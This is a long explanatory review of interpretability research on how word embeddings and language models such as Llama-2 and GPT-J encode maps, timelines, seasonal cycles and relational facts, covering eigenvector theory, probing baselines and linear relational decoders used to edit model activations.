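The pattern with eigenvalue 2.2 has the same value for every season, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average vector. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 give the leading coordinates. Scaling each of these patterns to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8 puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the matrix contained only similarities between pairs.

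The paired patterns are a cosine wave and a sine wave, each sampled at four points of the year. Waves appear for any number of words evenly spaced on a ring, because shifting every word one place leaves the matrix unchanged, and a shifted sine or cosine wave is still a combination of the same two waves.

Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because multiplying by the matrix replaces each word's value with a weighted sum in which nearby words count most. In a slow wave, neighbors have similar values and reinforce each other. In a fast wave they largely cancel, which is why the alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of only 0.2. If the association falls off as exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how quickly it fades, a wave of frequency k has an eigenvalue proportional to

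2σ ÷ (1 + σ²k²).

At high frequencies, doubling the frequency cuts the eigenvalue to about a quarter. With twelve months, the two lowest-frequency waves arrange the months in a circle, and the next waves bend that circle into a saddle shape.

### Years on a curve, states on a sheet

Historical years do not wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are at opposite ends. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave rises from the early years to the late ones, though it may turn near the ends. The next is high in the middle of the period and low at both ends, or the reverse. Plotted against each other, these two waves form an open curve shaped like a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples. Embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia follow the predicted curves closely. The main exceptions are kinks at the two world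 wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years no longer behave like the others.

This would explain why the timeline Modell found in Llama-2 is bent rather than straight. It may also explain the functions that picked out single decades, since several waves can add up to a bump over one decade and nearly cancel elsewhere. In that case, the model could represent the 1970s without a separate feature for that decade.

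Places vary in two dimensions, so the theory predicts that their representations lie on a curved sheet. The 48 contiguous US states aren't evenly spaced, which rules out an exact formula, so Karkada and colleagues built a matrix in which the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centers, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, and word embeddings, a text embedding model and a language model all showed similar patterns.

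A linear probe can read a coordinate from these waves because waves can add up to a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The first sine wave accounts for 61% of the variation in x, the first three for 83%, and the first ten for 94%. The probe can use the formula's coefficients, suitably rescaled, as its weights, so it can recover latitude well even if no single wave in the embedding matches latitude. Part of the conversion from waves to degrees therefore happens in the probe.

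Karkada and colleagues derive how the probe's error shrinks as it receives more components. If r is the number of components and D the number of dimensions (one for time, two for places), the unexplained share of the variation falls roughly as

r^(−1/D).

Halving the error takes about twice as many components for a timeline, but four times as many for a map. This fits the Llama-2 result that a few components put places and dates in roughly the right order, while a high R² took many more. The formula describes the best fit to the probe's training words. For probes trained on 60 years from the period 1900–2020 and tested on 60 others, the test error rose sharply as the number of components approached 60. Ridge regression removed the spike.

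### Erasing the links between months

So far, the circle seems to depend on how often months appear with each other. To test this, Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence matrix for the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as though months co-occurred only by chance. They left the other entries unchanged. This is a cleaner change than deleting every sentence that mentions two months, which would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words.

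Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. ("May" was left out when finding the circle because it is also a common verb.) The dot products between months also came close to the erased values.

The information came from other words whose use varies by season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with "August". A matrix with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle of months. Using the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, left the months out of order.

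In the four-seasons example, we can add four words, such as "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", that each belong to one season and follow the same pattern of similarities, both with the seasons and with each other. If we then set all 16 entries between seasons to zero, the leading waves still put the seasons on a circle in the right order, but the circle's radius shrinks from 0.63 to 0.42. With 40 such words instead of four, the radius shrinks only to 0.58.

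This effect requires compression. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the erased entries as zeros. But 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words are too few to reproduce every entry, so the embedding mainly captures patterns that many words share, such as the season.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. Let t be the time of year and t_i the time at which word i is most common. Its probability at time t is

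P(i | t) = P_i × (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. Assume also that words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed. Averaging over the year then gives

P_ij = P_iP_j × (1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The translation symmetry that the theory began by assuming now follows from the latent variable.

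The same model explains why the circle survives when the links between months are erased. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the erasure changes only 12 × 12 = 144 matrix entries. With enough seasonal words, this change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors.

### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs apply to word embeddings, and even there they need simplifications. The 2025 result holds for an approximation of word2vec that weights word pairs in a particular way. The main version of the 2026 theory also assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, although about half the eigenvalues of Wikipedia's matrix are negative. A weaker assumption gives the same shapes, but the predicted waves usually have the wrong overall size.

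For language models, Karkada and colleagues can only compare the predictions with activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, months form a circle and years a bent curve, as predicted. Other patterns come from how the model splits text into tokens. It splits numbers into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. The strongest pattern among the states mostly separated two-token names from the rest, and the researchers left it out of their comparison.

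Language models also use context, which the theory doesn't cover. A static embedding has only one vector for "May", whether the word means the month or the verb. When Gemma reads "May" alone, the word's activation is out of place on the circle of months in every layer. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", its activation moves into place as it passes through the layers.

Other work supports the idea that correlations in text shape what networks learn. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. The networks formed clusters of related words and circular arrangements, especially when trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small. The usual account of superposition had not explained these shapes, because researchers had mostly studied uncorrelated features.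 *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the eigenvector account to trees of categories, where words co-occur less the further apart they are.

None of this shows that a language model uses the resulting shapes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though the activations at the month's name contain the circle and it could in principle move six steps around that. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". After the reverse swap, it answered an addition problem with the sum from the months question, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with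 a month.

The model may still use the circle elsewhere, perhaps to work out that August is the eighth month. But it does the addition with the same mechanism, including the same 28 neurons, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These different subjects are connected through that shared mechanism rather than through the circle.

A model may also make no use of the positions between the points on a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the circle of weekdays in three models. If the circle represented continuous time, Monday evening should lie partway from Monday to Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the time of day moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next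 day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that days may be especially likely to form separate states because there are only seven, so the result might not apply to a continuous concept such as color. Wikipedia embeddings do have points between the months. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, all 365 fell along the predicted curve.

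### Statistics of text or structure of the world

On a deflationary reading of the theory, compressing word counts produces maps and circles automatically, so when we find them in a language model we learn about text but little about the model's understanding. The seasons example fits this reading because the calculation used no knowledge of the year. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* argues that even the maps people form don't strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory, which also fits. By Li and colleagues' standard, a map is not a learned world model if an equally simple function could recover it from the input data.

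On the other reading, the counts are evidence about geography as well as about writing habits. Louwerse and Zwaan argue that language reflects relations in the physical world, because what speakers know about it shapes which words they use together. The latent variable, season, strengthens this case. It affects word frequencies, often without being stated, and an embedding recovers it from weak associations spread over many words. This is a kind of integration, because even after the links between months are removed, the embedding can still place April next to March using associations with words about skiing and beaches.

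These readings are partly compatible, because a structure can come from text statistics and still match the world. They differ on how much that match matters. Recovering a hidden variable connects many pieces of evidence during learning, but integrated knowledge also requires a system to combine pieces of knowledge and revise them together. Llama 3.1's arithmetic suggests that combining them can depend on quite different mechanisms.

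Revision may be even harder, for the same reason that the circle survived. If changing a few entries barely moves the leading eigenvectors, then correcting them has as little effect as erasing them. A few sentences reporting that a fact has changed would hardly alter a map built from thousands of older associations.

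## How much of the map and timeline word associations alone recover

When Gurnee and Tegmark released their map of the world in October 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but argued that a correlation with the world does not amount to a model of it. People mention Dallas and Austin together in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee together in sentences about the Great Lakes. Older techniques had already produced rough maps from these patterns, and Marcus was not sure that large language models do this any better.

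He also passed on two points from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis was confident that the model would not use those positions if asked how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed one, and he took this as a sign that the model doesn't use the map. He also noted that the probe treats longitude as a line from −180° to 180° and doesn't account for the two ends meeting.

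The cities in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem, because the probe put them there. When the activations don't determine where a place is, a probe trained to minimize squared error predicts a point between the possible locations. If a name could belong to a town in England or one in New England, that point is in the ocean, even if the model would never give that as an answer. But if the probe causes some of the map's errors, some of the map's accuracy may also come from the probe. Davis's doubts about whether models use these maps also have some support, since Llama 3 8B hardly beat chance at picking which of two places was farther north.

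### Whether longitude closes into a circle

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe predicted longitude as a single number, so its map had to have an eastern and a western edge. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) used the same list of places but predicted three coordinates, which fix a point on a globe. With activations from Llama 3 8B, the predictions for held-out places were off by an average of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured straight through the Earth. Three coordinates remove the edges but don't show that the model stores a globe, because a probe that uses only country labels could assign three numbers to each country as easily as two.

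The axis that Feuerstein and colleagues built across the Pacific avoids this problem, but their axes for the rest of the world ordered cities less well. The correlation with the true order was 0.79 for the axis from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.70 for the axis from Budapest to Tokyo. They suspect the second correlation is low because the cities are close together.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found better evidence for a closed shape in how models represent the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, they gave seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters unfinished sentences about what lies near a given star, constellation or galaxy. They predicted the position of each of 188 objects on a sphere using a linear map from the activations' eight leading principal components, fitted to the other 187 objects. In six of the models, the best layers gave an R² of 0.65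 to 0.85 and a median error of 12° to 21°. A flat chart of the sky would need a coordinate that jumps at the edge of the chart, and they found no sign of one in these components.

These models represent the sky as a sphere rather than a strip with two ends. But a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so sorting objects into the right constellation or a neighboring one would give errors of about this size. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also leave open whether word co-occurrence explains the sphere. The theory of eigenvectors suggests that it could. Just as the slowest waves on a ring give a circle, the slowest waves on a sphere are its three coordinates, so words whose association depended only on their angular distance would form a sphere without any other knowledge of the sky. A more direct test is to apply the same probe to vectors that contain only word associations.

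### The same probes on static word embeddings

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, made an early comparison of this kind, using 3,527 cities. Linear probes had lower error than probes trained on shuffled coordinates, by 50% for Word2Vec, 36% for GPT-2 and 56% for the large version of BERT, a language model from Google. With small neural networks as probes, Word2Vec did best. The researchers concluded that language models encoded little more geography than Word2Vec, although larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark object that the largest model in the study had only 345 million parameters. Word2Vec also had far more training data, 150 billion words to BERT's roughly 3.3 billion.

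*World Properties without World Models*, by Elan Barenholtz, runs the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of world places and historical figures, with the same kind of probe and the same split into training and test names. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' static embeddings, which are 300-entry vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText. No network processes the name, so "Paris" contributes the same vector whether the place is in France or Texas.

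The averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, while probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 and 0.78. So language models improve on the older techniques, which Marcus had doubted, but word associations alone recover between half and three quarters of the variation that the Llama-2 probes explain. Cutting Llama-2's activations to 300 principal components lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02, so their larger number of entries does not explain the gap.

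Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with latitude or longitude, to find out what a probe on word vectors might be detecting. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to the names of American universities. Names of southern places are closer to words such as "dengue" and "mozambican". Removing the subspace spanned by country names lowered R² by about 0.09, more than removing the subspace spanned by matched random words. Removing the subspace spanned by words for the cardinal directions lowered R² no more than using random words did.

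An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns that share a name, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector, also static, for every Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. Such vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The table below covers only these, which are easier for every method, so the scores are a little higher than those above.

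| Source of the vectors | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Figures, R² (year of death) | Figures, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
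| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows come from the same text and training, so the difference between them shows how much a probe gains when each name has already been matched to the right entity, such as a particular Paris. With names matched this way, static vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and come within the margin of error of Llama-2-7B on year of death.

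The entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so one miss of 10,000 km counts as much as a hundred misses of 1,000 km. Pythia must therefore make many good predictions and some very bad ones, presumably for names it misidentifies or fails to identify. The entity vectors produce fewer extreme misses. Llama-2-7B does better than both on both measures, and its median error of 758 km is less than a third of the entity vectors'.

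### Coarse sorting and fine ordering

A high R² can reflect coarse sorting, which puts each item in the right group, such as a country or century, or fine ordering, which puts the items within a group in the right order. A map should provide both, but R² over the whole world mostly measures coarse sorting. A small example shows this. Its last two columns are the predictions of two imaginary probes.

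| City | Latitude | Average of its country | Order reversed within each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trento | 46° | 42° | 38° |
| Rome | 42° | 42° | 42° |
| Palermo | 38° | 42° | 46° |
| Pretoria | −26° | −30° | −34° |
| Durban | −30° | −30° | −30° |
| Cape Town | −34° | −30° | −26° |

The first probe's predictions contain no information about where a city is within Italy or South Africa, yet its R² is 0.99. The second probe exactly reverses the order of the cities within each country and still has an R² of 0.97.

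To measure coarse sorting on the real data, Barenholtz used an *oracle* that is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than even Llama-2-70B. An oracle for centuries scored 1.00 on year of death. To measure fine ordering, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated the remainders, so that the oracle would score 0. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia and 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, neither the language models nor the averaged word vectors scored above 0.12. This is unsurprising for year of death, because a probe with a typical error of 95 years can't order people who died in the same century.

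Another calculation suggests that most of Llama-2-7B's remaining errors come from confusing countries. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, even though every place in a country now had the same predicted coordinates. The activations also share most of their geographic signal with static word embeddings. Subtracting the part of the activations that the embeddings could predict removed at most a third of the activations' variance, but it lowered R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39.

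Century and country labels are only relatively coarse, because the test set has 29 centuries and well over a hundred countries. Putting every historical figure in the right century would produce a good timeline. The activations may contain the order of the centuries, or only a label for each, with the probe supplying the dates. The oracle's results can't show which is true, because the oracle also takes its dates and coordinates from the training data.

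### Leaving out whole continents and periods

As a more direct test, Barenholtz left each of five continents out of the probe's training data in turn and computed one R² over all the predictions for the omitted continents. Every score was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors −0.03 and −0.68.

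These scores look worse than they are. They are measured against the mean for all five continents, which a probe trained on only four has no access to. Without the Americas, for example, the average training place lies much farther east, so a probe that always predicted that average would miss American cities by more than 100°. I estimate from the sizes and rough positions of the continents that such a probe would score around −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2-7B's activations therefore seem to have helped the probe very little on an unseen continent, but they did not make its predictions worse.

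For year of death, Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one at a time. The language models did slightly better than predicting the mean, scoring 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia. GloVe scored −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16 and the entity vectors −0.27. The entity vectors had nearly equaled Llama-2-7B when every period was in the training data, but only Llama-2-7B's activations contained some order that extended to an unseen period. Most of this extension was interpolation, since Llama-2-7B's median error was about 100 to 130 years for the three middle periods but 509 years for the earliest and 337 for the latest. Feuerstein and colleagues saw something similar in news articles, where an axis built from dates near the target worked better than one for the whole five years, and they describe the time that their method recovers as a local ordering.

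The result for continents differs from that of Gurnee and Tegmark, whose probes put a missing country in roughly the right direction. One reason is that leaving out a continent also removes most of a country's neighbors from the training data, while leaving out a single country keeps them in. The measures also differ. Suppose the average training place is at 10° east and the probe puts Japan at 70° east instead of 138°. Gurnee and Tegmark would count this in the probe's favor because the direction is right, but the 68° error for every Japanese city lowers R².

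Both results are consistent with a patchwork of overlapping regional associations, which can locate a missing country from its neighbors but not a missing continent. If this explanation is right, static vectors should also place a missing country in roughly the right direction, but Barenholtz did not test this.

However, a probe's failure to extrapolate doesn't prove that the activations contain no map. If positions are encoded as a set of waves, as the theory of word co-occurrence predicts, a linear probe has to combine the waves into a straight line. Many combinations do this about equally well over the four continents used for training, and training doesn't favor one that stays straight over the fifth. The activations could form a complete curved surface, and a linear probe trained on part of it would still mispredict positions on the rest.

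### Order that the first probe missed

The weak ordering within countries is also partly due to the probe. Since 96% of the variation in latitude is between countries, a probe that minimizes total error mostly learns to tell countries apart, and its errors about countries then distort the order of places within them. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that could be predicted from a place's country and trained a new probe on the remainder. For historical figures, the same procedure used century of death instead of country. The table gives the correlations within groups for Llama-2-7B.

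| Activations | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Without country or century | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Also without what static word embeddings predict | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Also without an equally large random part | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

So Llama-2-7B has considerably more order within countries than the first probe found, and static word embeddings account for only part of it. This is the best evidence in the study for something finer than country labels. The model may still just be sorting places by state or province, since Modell found signs of individual American states in its activations. The entity vectors order latitudes within countries better than averaged words do (0.25 against 0.13), so they might also account for more of the remaining order. For historical figures,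 however, removing the static component almost eliminated the little order within centuries.

The comparison with entity vectors is also uneven, because a language model receives only a name and has to work out which place or person it refers to, while each entity vector is already tied to a specific one. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz uses them to show that fixed associations can support this much decoding, but does not conclude that language models work the same way.

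Model size also limits the study, since its largest model was Llama-2-7B and accuracy on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists rises with size. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used models up to 30 times larger but did not run their probes on static embeddings of the same stars, so it's unclear whether the gap between language models and static embeddings widens with size.

### What a successful probe can establish

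Li and colleagues had already said that more work would be needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's maps could be called a learned world model. Barenholtz's results suggest that the coarse map was available in the statistics of the training text. But Llama-2-7B's input for a place name is only a few tokens, and a probe on the average of their initial embeddings reaches just 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The score rises to 0.88 as the network processes the name. Decoding can therefore show that a network retrieves or works out where a place is, and comparing the result with a static baseline shows how much of it depends on that processing.

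Comparing a model with word associations alone can't show whether the structure inside the model functions as a map of the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the structure might serve only to track patterns in language, and match the world only because those patterns do. For the structure to represent the world itself, the paper requires that the model's processing be sensitive to the relations in question, such as the distance between two activations, and that the model's success at its tasks depend on how well those relations match the world. The second requirement is needed because internal structures can match irrelevant things. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches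 flies.

Static embeddings such as GloVe have no bearing on the first requirement, because they are not part of the model's processing and changing them would not change its answers. Editing Llama 2's activations changed the birth years it gave, and no GloVe score could explain that change. The edits by Chen and colleagues are weaker evidence of a map, because coarse sorting by country is enough to explain their effect.

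The second requirement is harder to test because true statements and likely ones usually coincide. In the same paper's example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has written about it yet. A model that answers "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland, even though it correctly predicts what people tend to write. Barenholtz proposes a related test for maps and timelines, using items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbors would suggest. A passage might introduce a town called New Osaka on the coast of Portugal. The average of the name's word vectors would stay close to Japan whatever the passage said. If the model uses a map, its activations for the name should move to Portugal, and its answers about the town's climate and distance from Madrid should change to match.

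## Attributes that many entities share

Latitude and year of birth are numbers, which a model can encode as positions along a direction. Most facts, such as which instrument a musician plays or which country a dish comes from, have words as values instead. If a model stored each of these facts as a separate entry, its knowledge would be fragmented. If it encodes "plays the trumpet" the same way for every trumpeter, and uses the same computation to find the correct instrument for any musician, then at least some of its facts share an encoding.

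### How a model completes "Miles Davis plays the"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences of this kind. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and found three steps:

1. Early layers add many attributes of Miles Davis to the activation at "Davis", the last token of his name. This is *subject enrichment*.
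2. Attention carries information about the relation, "plays the", to the end of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the requested attribute from the activation at "Davis".

To see which attributes a model adds to its representation of a subject, one study converted the activation at the subject's last token into scores for words, as the model does with its final activation, and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J when the words came from the average of the name's initial token embeddings. Setting the updates from ten early MLP layers to zero cut the share in GPT-2 by about 88%, while doing the same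 to attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

They found the order of the other two steps by blocking attention from the end of the prompt to selected words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation's words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject's words lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update at the end of the prompt had the model's answer as its highest-scoring word. The same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention was selecting an attribute and not just copying the most prominent one.

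These steps simplify how the model selects an attribute. Each attention part consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and can attend to different tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found heads that extract attributes from the subject even when the question is about something else. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of a range of possible answers, such as the names of sports, without raising the correct one more than the rest. The model adds up these contributions, and the correct answer can score highest because both kinds of heads raise its score.

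Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Davis" in "Miles Davis" is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the" or "was born in". Every question that starts with his name therefore uses the same activation, which the model fills with attributes before it processes the rest of the question. This is evidence against a simple form of fragmentation in which the model has a separate store of facts about Davis for each question. But some facts may be stored in the attention heads that extract them. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already linked the subject's name to the answer.

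### Deriving a linear map for a relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied the computation that leads from the enriched subject to the answer. Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model reads the next word. If c is the rest of the prompt, the model computes

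o = F(s, c).

F runs through many layers and is far from linear. But a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so close to any one subject s₀ we can approximate F by

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀).

W is the *Jacobian*, a matrix that records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives a matrix and an offset:

F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

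Calculus guarantees this only for activations close to s₀. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesized that for some relations it holds for every subject, so the map computed from one musician also works for the others. They computed W and b at eight subjects and averaged the results. If F is a straight line plus irregular deviations, the deviations should largely cancel in the average. Each of the eight prompts included the other seven facts as examples, so that the model would answer with an instrument rather than some other plausible word.

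The averaged matrix turned out to be too flat. For four relations, they measured how much o changes on the way from one subject's activation to another's, and the change was 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicted. They attribute this kind of error to normalization steps in the model, which rescale activations. To compensate, they multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J. The result is the *linear relational embedding* (LRE), or decoder, of the relation:

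LRE(s) = βWs + b.

An LRE comes from the derivatives of the model's own computation, whereas a probe's weights are fitted to the correct answers, so an LRE has much less opportunity to memorize who plays what. The method still involves some fitting, because the researchers searched for the best layer for each relation.

They scored each LRE in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model predict the same next token. *Causality* is the share of subjects for which an edit calculated from the LRE changes the model's answer to a chosen alternative.

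### Changing the trumpet to a guitar

To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers took a musician for whom it already answers "guitar", such as Cat Stevens. Let s′ and o′ be the two activations for Cat Stevens. If the relation is linear, then, leaving β aside, o′ − o = W(s′ − s). The change that the edit has to make to Miles Davis's activation is therefore

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

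Suppose an activation had only three entries, and the LRE computed a trumpet score by adding the first two entries and a guitar score by adding 1 to the second entry. The numbers below are invented.

| Subject | Activation | Trumpet score | Guitar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (3, 1, 5) | 4 | 2 |
| Cat Stevens | (−1, 4, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| Miles Davis after the edit | (−1, 4, 5) | 3 | 5 |

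To match Cat Stevens's scores, the guitar score has to rise by 3 and the trumpet score has to fall by 1. Only the second entry affects the guitar score, so it must rise by 3. That also raises the trumpet score by 3, so the first entry must fall by 4. The third entry, which might encode a birthplace, affects neither score and keeps Miles Davis's value.

A real W has thousands of directions, many of which barely affect the answer. An exact inverse would make very large changes along these directions, so Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse that keeps only the directions with the largest effects. Larger edits worked better, so they also left β out of the formula, which makes the edit larger than the derived one. After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

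### Results for 47 relations

The researchers tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Most of the relations were factual, such as a company's headquarters. The rest covered common sense (the color of a fruit), language (the past tense of a verb) and bias (the gender associated with an occupation). The researchers scored only the facts that the model stated correctly.

The study found a robust LRE, one that agreed with GPT-J on most subjects, for 48% of the relations. Averaged over all relations, faithfulness was 59% and causality 81%. An LRE can therefore be useful for editing the model's activations even when it doesn't reproduce the model's answers. For some relations, the edit worked about as well as replacing Miles Davis's whole activation with Cat Stevens's, which is the most an edit of this kind could achieve. LREs computed from the subject's initial embedding did much worse,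 so the linear map depends on enrichment.

Other relations had no usable linear map. No method scored above 6% on the relation between a company and its CEO, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Most of the worst-scoring relations had the names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode so many possible answers linearly in a single layer.

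A high faithfulness score isn't always informative either, because an LRE could do well on some relations by giving the same answer every time. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) dropped the relation between a landmark and its continent because 74% of the answers in the dataset are Antarctica.

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) provide more direct evidence of a shared code. They inverted the map from cities to countries and applied it to the activations for "France", which gave a single direction for "located in France" in the space of subject activations. They did the same for other attributes and assigned each new subject the attribute whose direction best matched its activation. In Llama-2-7B, this was correct for 81% of subjects, compared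 with 73% for a standard linear classifier. They also edited the subjects, for example by subtracting "located in England" from London's activation and adding "located in France". In 78% of cases, the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. One direction thus works for many entities, and the model's answer depends on it. They had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capital cities, because no two countries share a capital.

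### Decoders that work for other relations

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether each decoder held facts about only one relation by applying it to the subjects of all the others. If it did, the decoder that maps a city to its country would fail on foods. They extended the dataset to 79 relations so that more of them would overlap.

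Many decoders were interchangeable. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were each correct about 65% of the time on any of the three. The occupation decoder was more accurate on characteristics than the characteristic decoder was. Decoders for relations whose answer is a country formed another such group, whether the subject was a city or a food, and so did decoders for relations whose answer is an opposite. Decoders scored close to zero on relations that had no property in common with their own.

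Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than specific relations. Such a decoder finds the country that the model associates with a subject, whether the subject is a city in that country, like Tokyo, or a dish from it, like sushi.

Some overlaps don't involve meaning. The decoder for the first letter of a word also worked on superlatives, probably because "bright" and "brightest" begin with the same token. Another group of decoders, including those for a chip's manufacturer and the mathematician a theorem is named after, seemed mainly to copy the subject.

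If decoders extract only broad properties, something else must distinguish relations with the same type of subject and answer, such as a country's capital and its largest city. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the offset b accounts for much of this distinction. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The capital decoder got 12 capitals right, and it still got 12 right when they replaced its matrix with the largest-city decoder's. Using the capital decoder's matrix in the largest-city decoder reduced its correct answers from 12 to 8. The offset alone produced no correct answers. So the matrix mostly supplies information specific to the country, much of it common to both relations, and the offset shifts the answer toward a capital or a largest city.

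### Compressing the decoders

The overlap suggests that sets of decoders are highly repetitive. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a *tensor network*, which builds every matrix from shared parts. The network first reduces the subject's activation to a short list of numbers. A small set of shared matrices, combined differently for each relation, then transforms this list, and a final step expands the result to full size.

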